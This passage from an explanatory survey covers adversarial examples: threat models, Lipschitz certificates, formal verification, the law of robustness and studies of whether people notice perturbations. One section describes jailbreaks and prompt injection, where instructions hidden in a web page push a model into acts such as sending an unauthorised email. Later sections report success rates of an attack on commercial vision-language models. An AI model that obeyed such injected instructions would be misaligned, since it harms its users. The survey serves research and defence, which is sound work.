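The lemma is correct, but alignment is a demanding condition. It requires every picture of a panda to be closer to every other panda than to any gibbon. Even the task of classifying a pixel as light or dark fails this condition under ordinary distance, because 0.51, which is light, is closer to 0.49, which is dark, than to 0.9, which is light. Yet that task is trivial, and small perturbations preserve the label of every pixel not too close to 0.5. The lemma therefore rules out a simple distance that is aligned with a hard task, but not a distance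 that is reliable over short ranges.

Misalignment also doesn't force every model to fail. A perfect classifier has no invariance examples, because its answer changes exactly when the true label does. The conflict is in the training objective, which applies one norm and one budget in all directions. If the budget is too small, the objective leaves out some harmless changes, and if it is too large, the objective rewards wrong answers.

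### Attackers who are not confined to small changes

Naming the oracle settles which answers are wrong, but not which inputs an attacker can produce. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that security papers had chosen an unrealistic set. They inferred a common set of rules from well over fifty papers: the attacker receives a random input and may add a perturbation of limited norm. They then looked for real situations under five alternative sets of rules:

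| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A change to a given input that no person can detect | none that they found compelling |
| Any change that preserves the content | a pirated boxing match, cropped to evade a copyright filter |
| Any input that does not look suspicious | a hidden command to a voice assistant in an advertisement |
| Any input with the required content | spam, or malware that still works |
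| Anything at all | a fake face to unlock a stolen phone |

The viewers of the pirated match want the attacker to succeed and will tolerate obvious changes. In other cases, a subtle change would help the attacker but isn't necessary.

Their best-known criticism concerns the altered stop sign that is supposed to make a self-driving car crash. An attacker could instead knock the sign over or cover it with a bag, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works on every model. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the car needs to cope with a missing sign anyway.

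They also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered inputs until one fails. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attacks got 12.7% of unaltered pictures wrong, so about one picture in eight would succeed. Any defence that raises the ordinary error rate makes this attack easier. Goodfellow, one of the co-authors, disagreed in the paper with part of this argument. He thought the share of inputs that fail matters less for security than whether the failures are easy to find, repeatable and common to many models.

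Gilmer and colleagues tested Mądry and colleagues' digit-recognition network, then the best defence of its kind, against attacks that kept the digit readable but did not limit the size of the change. When they changed only background pixels, the network's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also fooled it, typically within six attempts. The background changes were so large under every norm that a limit loose enough to include them would also include images of other digits, so training with a larger limit would not solve the problem.

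Defenders of the norm ball (the set of all perturbations within the budget) reply that it was always meant to be a simple test case. Gilmer and colleagues themselves report that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended it as a toy problem. It is useful because, if changes below a certain size never alter the true label, a researcher can test a model on countless new images without asking anyone to label them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, which Goodfellow co-wrote, concedes that the test is highly limited, but argues that a model that fails it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

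This defence holds only for budgets that preserve the label. Under a larger budget, a model can fail the test by giving the right answer, as it would by recognising the 9. The defence also assumes that the realistic attacker can make the small changes in the test. The PDF attacker of Biggio and colleagues could not remove keywords, so a model's weakness to removals would not have mattered. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. Gilmer and colleagues note that the best solutions had optimised the norm-ball score directly and seemed not to work against other kinds of attack.

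By 2024 researchers had begun to study less restricted attacks, but Fenaux and Kerschbaum judged in another survey titled *SoK* that the criticism still partly held. Like Goodfellow, they count any input crafted to cause a mistake as an adversarial example, and they call it "grounded" if it was made from a harmless original. Under their definitions, an example made with a small perturbation is a special case.

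### Text and open-ended answers

Text has no equivalent of a faint change to every pixel, because a reader can see any changed word. Counting changed words also does little to show whether the meaning has changed, because replacing one word can turn "the film was good" into either "the movie was good" or "the film was bad".

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) therefore drops imperceptibility. It defines a successful adversarial example as a change that fools the model and satisfies a set of linguistic constraints, which depend on the application. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) explains the four types:

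- **Semantics:** the meaning stays the same.
- **Grammaticality:** the change adds no grammatical errors, such as a future tense for a present event.
- **Overlap:** the new text stays close to the old one, character by character.
- **Non-suspicion:** nothing looks out of place, as a word from Shakespeare would in an academic paper.

The 2020 paper checked two leading attacks that swap words for synonyms and found that the altered texts often broke the constraints on meaning, grammar or suspicion. Training a model on examples from one of the attacks, TextFooler, lowered its accuracy, but training on examples from a version with stricter constraints did not.

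*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) separates validity from naturalness, which the image definitions tend to merge. An altered text is valid if people still give it the original label, even if it reads clumsily. It is natural if people do not suspect an alteration, even if its meaning has changed. To test validity, the study compares people's accuracy on original and altered texts, since a drop would mean that many of the alterations had changed the true label. It tests naturalness partly by asking people to pick out the altered words.

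All these tests assume that the task has a right label. Free-text tasks for language models often don't have one, and Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that this makes adversarial problems harder to define, solve and evaluate. Their main example is the jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce harmful content despite its safeguards. Image attacks needed a limit on distance from the original image because replacing a cat with a dog is not an interesting attack. A harmful answer is unwanted whatever the input, so a jailbreak has no original to stay close to and no natural norm for measuring distance.

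But some restriction is still necessary, because otherwise asking a model to repeat harmful text that the user has just supplied would count as a successful attack on many models, although it reveals no new weakness. The oracle is also uncertain, because "harmful" has no formal definition. Researchers commonly use another language model to judge the answers, and many such judges count any answer that is not a refusal as a success, even a harmless one. A defence that filters answers in much the same way as the judge can score almost perfectly but be ineffective where the judge is wrong. Non-experts also struggle to judge answers, for example to tell whether instructions for a bomb would work.

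Rando and colleagues argue that even a ban on certain outputs is hard to specify and test, because an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions. They are responding to the argument that jailbreaks should be the easier problem, since a language model only has to avoid certain answers, while an image classifier must label guacamole as "guacamole" and never give a cat that label.

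The lack of a norm and the lack of a clear oracle are separate problems. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that a language model reads, such as a web page, to make the model act against its user's wishes. The possible inputs are as unlimited as for jailbreaks, but success can be easy to check, for instance by seeing whether the model sent an unauthorised email.

Rando and colleagues, who include Carlini and Tramèr, consider it useful for a paper to demonstrate a real danger even if nobody can define "harmful" precisely. For scientific understanding, they recommend narrow problems with exact rules, such as jailbreaks limited to a fixed-length prefix or a bounded number of changes to a sentence. Such rules would again be artificial. They cite the norm ball as the model to follow, although they describe robustness within it as still largely unsolved.

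## The continuity analogy and the demand for smoothness

A norm-ball test checks one input at a time. Many researchers would prefer a property that rules out failures around every input, and they usually call it smoothness. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes robustness as the requirement that a network "behave smoothly", so that a small change to the input never causes a large spike in the output. A network learns from a finite number of examples and nobody can test it on all other inputs, but if it is smooth, its good behaviour on the tested inputs extends at least to their neighbours.

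The idea gets much of its appeal from continuity. If a function is continuous at an input, then for every output tolerance τ there is a radius ε such that changing the input by less than ε changes the output by less than τ. By analogy, a sound classifier should give the same label everywhere within some radius of each input. Half the margin can serve as the tolerance, because the label cannot change if every logit moves by less than that. The requirement also doesn't depend on a list of known attacks or an oracle to label the changed images.

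### Why continuity is not enough, and a continuous label is too much

Requiring continuous logits adds nothing, because ReLU networks already have them, including those that attackers fool. As the first section explained, even the panda picture has a safe radius, but it is too small to be useful.

No classifier can meet a demand for a continuous label if it uses at least two labels on a connected set of inputs, meaning one in which a continuous path joins any two inputs. As noted earlier, when a picture of a panda fades gradually into a picture of a gibbon, the label must switch at some image, and arbitrarily small changes to that image can change its label.

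The argument also applies to the human oracle. A person who has to give every stage one label must switch labels somewhere, and allowing the answer "unsure" only replaces one jump with two. The oracle can still be continuous almost everywhere, as the previous section explained. The share of people who answer "panda" may fall gradually during the fade, but that share is a score, like a logit, rather than a label.

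People want a model to have a safe radius of useful size around the inputs it will receive. This quantitative demand reverses the order in which ε and τ are chosen. In the definition of continuity, τ comes first, and it is enough that some positive ε works, however small. A robustness requirement fixes ε first, for example at 8/255, and requires the output to stay within the tolerance τ over that whole distance. The function 1000x is continuous but fails the robustness requirement for ε = 0.001 and τ = 0.5.

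### From a Lipschitz constant to a safe radius

The Lipschitz constant turns the quantitative demand into a formula. Suppose the logits, taken together as a list z of k numbers, satisfy

‖z(x + r) − z(x)‖₂ ≤ L‖r‖₂ for all x and r

Let m be the margin at x. For another label to catch up with the winner, the gap between their logits has to shrink by at least m. The shortest way to do this is for the winner's logit to fall by m/2 and the other to rise by m/2. The list of logits then moves a distance of √((m/2)² + (m/2)²) = m/√2, and any other way of closing the gap moves it farther. Since r moves the logits by at most L‖r‖₂, the label holds whenever

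‖r‖₂ < m / (√2 L)

Brau and colleagues call this radius a certificate. Once L is known, computing the radius takes a single pass through the network. They also give versions for other norms, and under L∞ the √2 becomes 2.

The certificate can be exact. In the linear digit example, the score was s = 0.5, its slope was 0.28 and the boundary was 1.79 away. If the two logits are s/2 and −s/2, then L is 0.198 and the formula gives 1.79. If the logits are s and 0, the labels and probabilities are the same, but L is 0.28 and the certificate shrinks to 1.26. Bounding the slope of the gap between the logits, instead of the slope of the whole list, gives 1.79 in both cases.

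Curvature does not appear in the formula, so a score can give a perfect certificate and still fail a test for low curvature. For a two-class problem, the best possible score is the distance to the decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. Its slope is 1 almost everywhere, so it is not especially flat, and it has creases wherever two boundary points are tied for nearest. Brau and colleagues describe networks designed to approximate this score.

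A comparison by Brau and colleagues shows that the margin alone does not determine how robust a network is. For one CIFAR-10 photograph, an ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. For the same photograph, a network with L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24, more than three times that distance, although this radius corresponds to a margin of only 0.34.

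### The bounds for AlexNet

Szegedy and colleagues had already computed Lipschitz bounds for AlexNet, one layer at a time. A layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, and the largest singular value of that matrix is the most it can stretch any change. The ReLU step that follows never lengthens a change. The bounds were:

| Conv. 1 | Conv. 2 | Conv. 3 | Conv. 4 | Conv. 5 | Full 1 | Full 2 | Full 3 |
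|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.75 | 10 | 7 | 7.5 | 11 | 3.12 | 4 | 4 |

A change that passes through all eight layers can grow by a factor of at most the product, about 790,000. With this L, a margin of 2 certifies a radius of about 0.000002. One step on the brightness scale of an image file is 0.0039, so the certificate does not cover changing one colour value by one step. With L = 1, the same margin would certify a radius of 1.41.

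The product also leaves out AlexNet's contrast-normalisation layers, for which Szegedy and colleagues derive a separate factor. They treat max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window, as never lengthening a change. That is true if the windows do not overlap, but AlexNet's do, so one value can count several times. The full bound would probably be even larger.

None of this proves that adversarial examples exist. The attacks on AlexNet used perturbations with an average L2 length of about 2.5, more than a million times the radius that a margin of 2 certifies, and the product does not determine where between those two figures the true distance lies. The product is loose because it is calculated as if the direction each layer stretches most were also the one the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer multiplies its first input by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the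 next layer does the opposite. Each has a constant of 10, so the product is 100, but together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1.

Szegedy and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that large bounds do not imply adversarial examples, while small ones rule them out. Brau and colleagues make a stronger claim, that the large bounds explain why nearly identical images can receive very different scores. The claim about small bounds also needs a qualification, because a small bound rules out nearby adversarial examples only if the margin is not equally small. For example, dividing all the logits by a million would bring AlexNet's bound below 1 without moving any decision boundary.

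Better methods bound the whole network at once or control L during training. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) reports a certified bound of 9.8 for a digit network with 97.1% accuracy. With that L, a margin of 2 would certify a radius of about 0.14. For a CIFAR-10 network, one of the paper's methods lowered the bound from 35.45 to 13.58.

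### Three versions of the demand in formal verification

Researchers in formal verification, who prove properties of programs, have written the demand in three main forms. Each must hold for every r with ‖r‖ ≤ ε:

| Requirement | Condition |
|---|---|
| Constant label | f(x + r) = f(x) |
| Bounded output change | ‖z(x + r) − z(x)‖ ≤ τ |
| Lipschitz bound | ‖z(x + r) − z(x)‖ ≤ L‖r‖ |

The Lipschitz bound implies a bounded output change with τ = Lε. The reverse does not always hold, since a step function with a single jump of 0.1 has a bounded output change with τ = 0.1 but no finite L. *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* concludes that some models have a bounded output change without meeting the Lipschitz bound for any L. This is true of functions in general, but ReLU networks always have a finite L, so they can fail the Lipschitz bound only for a particular choice of L.

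Bounded output change does not guarantee a constant label. If two logits are 2.0 and 1.9, lowering the first by 0.1 and raising the second by 0.1 reverses their order. If τ limits the change in each logit separately, the label is guaranteed to stay the same only where the margin exceeds 2τ. Izza and Marques-Silva object to bounded change for classifiers because the label can change in this way. The output can also change a lot while the label stays constant, as when the margin falls from 10 to 1.

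Katz and colleagues see an advantage in bounded change being less closely tied to the label. A constant-label requirement needs a different radius for each input near a genuine class boundary, where the label ought to change, but bounded change can use the same ε and τ everywhere. They wanted to prove bounded change for every pair of nearby inputs in a region, which *Reluplex* (2017) calls global robustness. But that proof must follow two copies of the network at once, over a much larger set of inputs. The Reluplex verifier could do this only for networks with a few dozen units, compared with several hundred when one of the two inputs was fixed.

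They therefore recommended bounded change around individual inputs, and tested it on a prototype system for avoiding aircraft collisions. With ε at 0.018, one of its networks met the requirement at three of five inputs for τ = 0.01, at four for τ = 0.02 and at all five for τ = 0.03. The slowest proof took more than ten hours on one machine. (Their letters are the reverse of the ones here, with δ for the input and ε for the output.)

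*Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* compared the requirements on small networks trained on pictures of clothing. The figures are the shares of test images for which a verifier proved each requirement. The first row is stricter than a constant label, since the label must also be correct:

| Requirement | Ordinary training | Trained for bounded change | Trained for a Lipschitz bound |
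|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label throughout | 1.5% | 2.0% | 34.0% |
| Bounded output change | 0.5% | 65.8% | 100% |
| Lipschitz bound | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Training for the strongest requirement gave the best results on the two weaker ones. The last column also shows a large gap between stability and correctness. The network's output in that column stayed within the tolerance around every image, but the verifier could prove the right label for only a third of them. Small margins would explain this, since a network whose output barely varies with its input can satisfy any bound on change. The zeros in the bottom row depend on the chosen L, since all these networks would pass if L were large enough.

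For classifiers, the standard is still that the label must not change. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 39 verification methods, uses this standard and keeps an output tolerance for tasks whose answer is a continuous quantity. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) studies one such task, steering, and checks that the output changes by at most L/ε near training inputs. A Lipschitz bound over a distance of ε would be Lε, so when ε is 0.1 the study's limit is 100 times looser.

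*Robustness of Neural Networks* relaxes the Lipschitz bound in another way. It draws pairs of inputs at random from the data and requires the bound to hold, with high probability, for those that are close together. This suits settings without an attacker, but the result depends on how people model the data. Two independently chosen photographs are practically never within 8/255 of each other in every pixel, so if the data are photographs, the condition covers hardly any of the pairs that matter here.

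### Do real classes leave enough room?

A smooth score needs room to change between one class and the next. If a panda and a gibbon were only 0.01 apart, no classifier could get both right and keep each label over a radius of 0.01. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured this room in four image collections. For each image, they found the closest training image with a different label under L∞:

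| Collection | Smallest distance, training images | Smallest distance, test to training | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

Every distance is more than twice the budget, so the balls around images of different classes do not overlap. These figures exclude a few bad examples. Yang and colleagues removed three of SVHN's 73,257 training examples because the dataset contained a duplicated image with conflicting labels and one very noisy image. They also found three pairs of duplicates and two noisy images in Restricted ImageNet.

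Yang and colleagues then proved that separation is enough for a perfect robust classifier to exist. Suppose images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, where r is a distance and not the perturbation. The classifier scores each class by the distance from x to the nearest possible image of that class, and chooses the class with the smallest score. For a genuine picture of a cat, the "cat" score is 0 and every other score is at least 2r. Moving the picture by less than r keeps the "cat" score below r and all the others above r, so the answer is still "cat". No score changes by more than the picture does, so each has a Lipschitz constant of 1. (Yang and colleagues divide the scores by r, which makes the constant 1/r.) For CIFAR-10, 2r would be 0.212, so r would be 0.106, more than three times the usual perturbation budget.

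They conclude from this that robustness and accuracy do not inherently conflict. The theorem establishes that such a classifier exists if the classes are separated. But the measurements cover finite collections, and a larger sample could contain closer pairs. L∞ separation is also easy to achieve, because two CIFAR-10 images are at least 0.212 apart if just one of their 3,072 colour values differs by that much. The classifier in the proof also needs the distance to every possible picture of a cat, for example, which nobody can compute. If it uses distances to a finite training set instead, it copies the label of the nearest training image, and the theorem does not guarantee that this is accurate on new pictures.

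Yang and colleagues knew that a classifier can exist without training being able to find it. The three training methods that gave the most robust networks in their tests also gave the smoothest ones around the data, but these networks did much worse on test images than on training images. Adding dropout, which switches off random units during training, narrowed this gap for two of the methods.

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that separation between classes does not guarantee that the data are sufficient to learn a robust classifier. For any number of training examples, it constructs a family of two-class problems in which a perfectly robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but no method can learn one that is both accurate and robust from that many examples. The label is the sign of one number in the input, so a linear classifier that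 uses this number is always right, but an attacker can flip the sign with a small change. The signs of the other numbers also determine the label, and small changes cannot flip them, but the rule that connects them to the label is too complicated to learn from the available examples.

*Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) draws a more pessimistic conclusion from close pairs, that any network fitting two very close training images of different classes must have a large Lipschitz constant near them. *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) adds that a global limit on the constant can stop the training error from reaching zero unless the limit is large, for example above 4. The CIFAR-10 figures give a similar number, since an output that rises from 0 to 1 between images 0.212 apart must reach a slope of at least 1/0.212, or about 4.7.

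That calculation assumes that the outputs must reach 0 and 1. But the label depends only on the order of the scores, and the distance scores of Yang and colleagues classify every image correctly with a Lipschitz constant of 1. A close pair limits the radius that any classifier can certify around those two images but does not impose a minimum on L. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* also notes that robustness does not require a Lipschitz function. A classifier that switches abruptly from 0 to 1 halfway between two images has no finite Lipschitz constant, yet its output stays the same from each image almost to the midpoint.

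### The law of robustness

A smooth fit may also need a much larger network. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider a model with p parameters that fits N training examples, each a list of n numbers. Let σ² be the noise level, meaning the part of the variation in the labels that the inputs cannot explain. If the model's average squared error on the training data is below σ² by at least some amount η, then with high probability

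L ≥ C · (η/σ) · √(Nn/p)

where C stands for a constant and some logarithmic factors. The inputs are scaled so that typical distances between them are around 1. Ignoring the factors in front of the root, a model of 784-pixel images with one parameter per training example must have an L of at least about 28. To bring L down to about 1, it needs 784 parameters per example.

The theorem has three main assumptions:

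- **Parameters:** they are not extremely large, and a small change to them changes the model's output only a little.
- **Inputs:** they come from a distribution with a property called isoperimetry, or from a mixture of such distributions. It means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. Uniformly random points on a sphere in many dimensions have this property.
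- **Labels:** they contain some noise, so σ² is above zero.

The core of the proof is a counting argument. Suppose the labels are coin tosses, 1 or −1, and take one fixed function with constant L. By isoperimetry, it cannot be near 1 on many inputs and near −1 on many others. For at least one of the two values, the probability that the function is near it is at most about exp(−n/L²), so the chance of matching all N coin tosses is at most about exp(−Nn/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) functions, again up to logarithmic factors. One of them is likely to fit the labels only if p is at least about Nn/L², and solving for L gives the law.

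The bound is close to the best possible. Random points on a sphere are far enough apart that each can have its own smooth bump, with the height its label requires. These bumps fit all the data with an L of about 1 and use N(n + 1) parameters.

Bubeck and Sellke apply the law to real images in a discussion they call "highly speculative". They replace n with a smaller effective dimension, because photographs do not vary freely in every pixel. For handwritten digits, an effective dimension of 15 to 150 gives an estimate of 1 to 10 million parameters. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. For ImageNet, the estimate is 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the largest robustly trained networks at the time had at most about a billion.

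The law applies only to models whose training error is below the noise level. It does not apply if training stops before that point, or if the data has no noise, in which case a small smooth model might fit perfectly. The law also concerns only the model's steepest slope. Bubeck and Sellke note that a model can fit the data while its average squared slope is extremely small, so a large L does not show that the model is steep around typical inputs. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the assumption about the input distribution and finds that a number of parameters proportional to N, with no factor of n, may be enough in general.

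### Networks built to have a small constant

Designers can fix L in advance instead of measuring it after training. If no layer enlarges a change to its input, the whole network has a constant of at most 1. *LiST* (2026) notes that certified defences have traditionally fixed L at exactly 1. In principle, this does not restrict the labels a network can assign, because dividing any network's logits by its constant gives L = 1 and leaves the labels unchanged. Keeping the margins large at the same time is the hard part.

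A layer that shortens changes to its input also shrinks the margin, so designers prefer layers that preserve the length of those changes. An orthogonal matrix does this because it only rotates or reflects its input. Brau and colleagues distinguish three ways to obtain one. The first adds a training penalty that can push the weights towards orthogonality but does not guarantee it. The second uses a formula to convert unrestricted parameters into an orthogonal matrix at every step. The third restricts the optimiser to orthogonal matrices. ReLU is a poor match for such layers because it discards every negative value, so many of these networks sort pairs of values or take absolute values instead.

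The training loss has to change too. In a network with L = 1, the margin is at most √2 times the distance to the decision boundary. For an image 0.24 from the boundary, the margin is at most 0.34, which the softmax turns into two-class probabilities of 58% and 42%. Ordinary cross-entropy would keep rewarding higher confidence than the network can reach. Designers therefore divide the logits by an adjustable "temperature", and often subtract √2·ε from the correct class's logit during training, so that this logit has to exceed the others by enough to certify the budget.

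The best recent results come from Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, who trained such networks with up to two billion parameters. Their network has no convolutions. It mixes neighbouring parts of an image by shifting some of the values sideways, up or down, which preserves length exactly. These are the results on CIFAR-10, where each certified figure is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and with a certified L2 radius of at least the stated size:

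| Network | Unaltered images | Radius 0.14 | Radius 0.28 | Radius 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley (2021) | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| AOL (2022) | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet (2025) | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| LipNeXt, larger, with generated images | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

AOL shows the trade-off between the columns. It beats the smaller LipNeXt at the largest radius but labels far fewer unaltered images correctly. The model in the last row was also trained on artificial images from a diffusion model. Without these images, enlarging LipNeXt raised ordinary accuracy but lowered certified accuracy. Brau and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 measurement in which doubling the training data added about 5% to certified accuracy.

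Carlini and Wagner's attack fooled an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at an average L2 distance of 0.17, so a guarantee at 0.42 for more than half of the images is progress. But the radii are still modest. The standard L∞ budget of 8/255 allows changes with an L2 length of up to 1.74, and a certificate for 0.42 covers only a small part of those changes. The percentages are also not comparable with robust accuracy under L∞.

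ImageNet is much harder. The largest LipNeXt certifies 41.2% of images at a radius of 0.14, with 57.0% accuracy on unaltered images. A version trained for a radius of 1 certifies 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for an earlier network, but labels only 41.0% of unaltered images correctly. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, making a 32-layer network four times as wide raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, while doubling the depth from 64 to 128 layers did not help. Two billion parameters is 5 to 50 times fewer than Bubeck and Sellke's estimate for ImageNet. The gains from width are consistent with their law but are weak evidence for it, since larger networks usually do better at ordinary classification too.

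Randomised smoothing is another way to get a Lipschitz bound, and it works with any classifier. It adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. Brau and colleagues explain that the vote shares, once converted to positions on the bell curve, can change no faster than a limit that depends only on the amount of noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the top two classes get 90% and 10% of the votes, their positions are 1.28 and −1.28, and the certified radius is 0.5/2 × 2.56 = 0.64. The vote shares are estimates, so the certificate can be wrong, usually with a probability below 0.1%. Smoothing also takes thousands to tens of thousands of passes per image, according to Hu and colleagues, whereas a Lipschitz network needs one.

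A certificate is only as reliable as its value of L. The power method, a common way to find a matrix's largest singular value, approaches it from below, so stopping early gives an L that is too small and a radius that is too large. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check that found exploitable errors in the original program for GloRo, a well-known Lipschitz method. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, but some of the certified images had adversarial examples within that distance.

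## Do small perturbations stay invisible and keep the label?

A certificate guarantees that a model gives one answer everywhere within some distance of an image. This is desirable only if the right answer also stays the same over that distance. Researchers often justify the assumption by saying that the allowed changes are too small to see, but that combines three separate questions. Can people see the change? Does it sway their judgement of the picture? And does it change the right label? The answers can differ:

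| Change | Visible? | Sways people? | Changes the right label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A line drawn across a readable 7 | yes | no | no |
| A cat picture altered towards "dog" and shown for a sixteenth of a second | yes | sometimes | no |
| Twenty pixels edited so that a 3 becomes a 5 | yes | yes | yes |
| A grey square raised from 0.499 to 0.501, when the task is to say whether it is brighter than 0.5 | no | no | yes |

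The grey square is a special case because a light meter, not a person, determines the right label. When a person looking at the picture determines it, a change that nobody can see is unlikely to alter the label. But a visible change may also leave the label unchanged, as the line across the 7 does, so the fact that people notice a perturbation is not evidence that it changes the label.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) argue in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that the definition should not require invisibility. They wanted to find out whether adversarial examples can fool people. If the definition required that people see no change, or that the wrong answer differ from a person's, it would rule this out in advance.

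*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) makes label preservation and invisibility separate conditions. Its definition covers attacks that do not limit the change to each pixel, such as recolouring a wall. The altered picture must get the same label from most people as the original does, and a different label from the model. People must also rate it, on average, about as unmodified as they rate genuine pictures. Because this comparison is with genuine pictures in general rather than with the original, a wall may change from white to green and still pass if green walls look natural.

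### Can people see the change?

The most direct test is to show people altered and unaltered pictures and ask which are which. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, recruited 330 people online and showed each 50 pictures of birds, 224 by 224 pixels. The pictures were ten photographs, each shown unaltered and attacked with L∞ budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. People almost always missed the smallest changes. They spotted most of the pictures altered by 4/255 or more, and over 80% of those altered by 8/255. Redgrave and Czajka conclude that changes of 8/255 may be too easy to notice to count as truly successful attacks.

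Participants could detect the alterations more easily because they knew to look for them, had seen examples, and viewed each bird in several versions, including the original. Someone who came across one of these pictures without warning would probably notice less.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, found much lower detection rates. Their attack, M-Attack-V2, alters a picture so that commercial vision-language models, which answer questions about images, describe the content of a different picture. Participants saw 25 altered and 25 unaltered pictures in random order. The last column averages their accuracy on the two kinds:

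| Budget | Altered pictures spotted | Unaltered pictures wrongly flagged | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 42% | 2% | 70% |
| 8/255 | 27.4% | 6.9% | 60% |

People did better than the 50% expected from guessing at both budgets, so they could tell the pictures apart to some extent. They were also cautious about flagging pictures, especially at 16/255, where they almost never flagged an unaltered one. More suspicious viewers would probably have caught some of the 58% of altered pictures that passed.

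At a perturbation budget of 8/255, people spotted more than 80% of the altered pictures in one study and 27.4% in the other. The studies used different pictures, attacks and instructions, so the gap has no single clear cause, but it shows that the budget alone doesn't determine how often people notice the changes.

Zhao and colleagues also compared four attacks at the same budget of 16/255. They showed ten participants 40 pictures each, ten from each attack, told them that half were altered, and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most altered. Participants picked 84% of the pictures from AnyAttack, 54% of those from SSA-CWA, and about 30% of those from M-Attack-V2 and its predecessor. These figures rank the attacks but are not detection rates, because all 40 pictures were in fact altered and picking 20 of them forces the average to 50%.

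The ranking does not follow the average size of the change either. In the paper's main tests, SSA-CWA changed each colour value by 0.059 on average and AnyAttack by 0.054, yet participants chose AnyAttack's pictures much more often. The pattern of a change evidently matters as well as its size.

Attacks succeed less often when their perturbations must stay hard to see. In one series of tests, M-Attack-V2 succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 13% of pictures with a perturbation budget of 4/255, 44% at 8/255 and 68% at 16/255. People begin to notice the perturbations at the budgets that work best against this model.

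People can also notice attacks that do not limit the change to each pixel. Fazlija and colleagues had 346 people rate pictures from six such attacks, three that change colours and three that use diffusion models, and found that none was imperceptible. They criticise earlier human studies of such attacks for omitting safeguards such as attention checks and a calculation of how many participants the study needs. The comparison of the four attacks above deserves the same caution because it rests on ten people.

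### The same distance can mean very different pictures

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, asked whether a small norm of the difference between two pictures is necessary for them to look alike, and whether it is sufficient. They show that it is not necessary, using small photographs that another team had shifted and rotated slightly. The photographs still look much the same, but at least 3,010 of their 3,072 colour values differ, and at least one value differs by 0.87 or more.

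To test sufficiency, Sharif and colleagues recruited 399 people and divided them among three studies, one for each norm. In each study, one group saw unaltered pictures. A second group saw adversarial versions designed to fool a network but not people. A third saw versions with changes of about the same size, designed to mislead people as well. Each person labelled 25 pictures, choosing from ten labels. If the groups disagree about what a picture shows, its versions cannot be very similar.

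For the digits, a team member edited the third group's images by hand and changed about 35 of the 784 pixels on average. For the photographs from CIFAR-10, an algorithm raised or lowered SSIM, a standard score of how alike two images look, while keeping the size of the change within the limit. The last three columns give the share of answers that matched the original label:

| Norm and images | Size of change | Unaltered | Designed to fool the network only | Designed to mislead people too |
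|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, digits | about 4.5% to 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, photographs | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞, photographs | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

Changing a few dozen pixels can leave a digit readable or turn it into another digit. The norm can be the same in both cases because it does not depend on which pixels change.

The participants' confidence suggests that the digits and the photographs failed in different ways. People who saw the misleading digits rated their confidence at 4.19 on a scale from 1 to 5, so they apparently saw a clear but different digit. Confidence was lower for the misleading photographs, at about 3, probably because many of them had become hard to recognise without looking like anything else.

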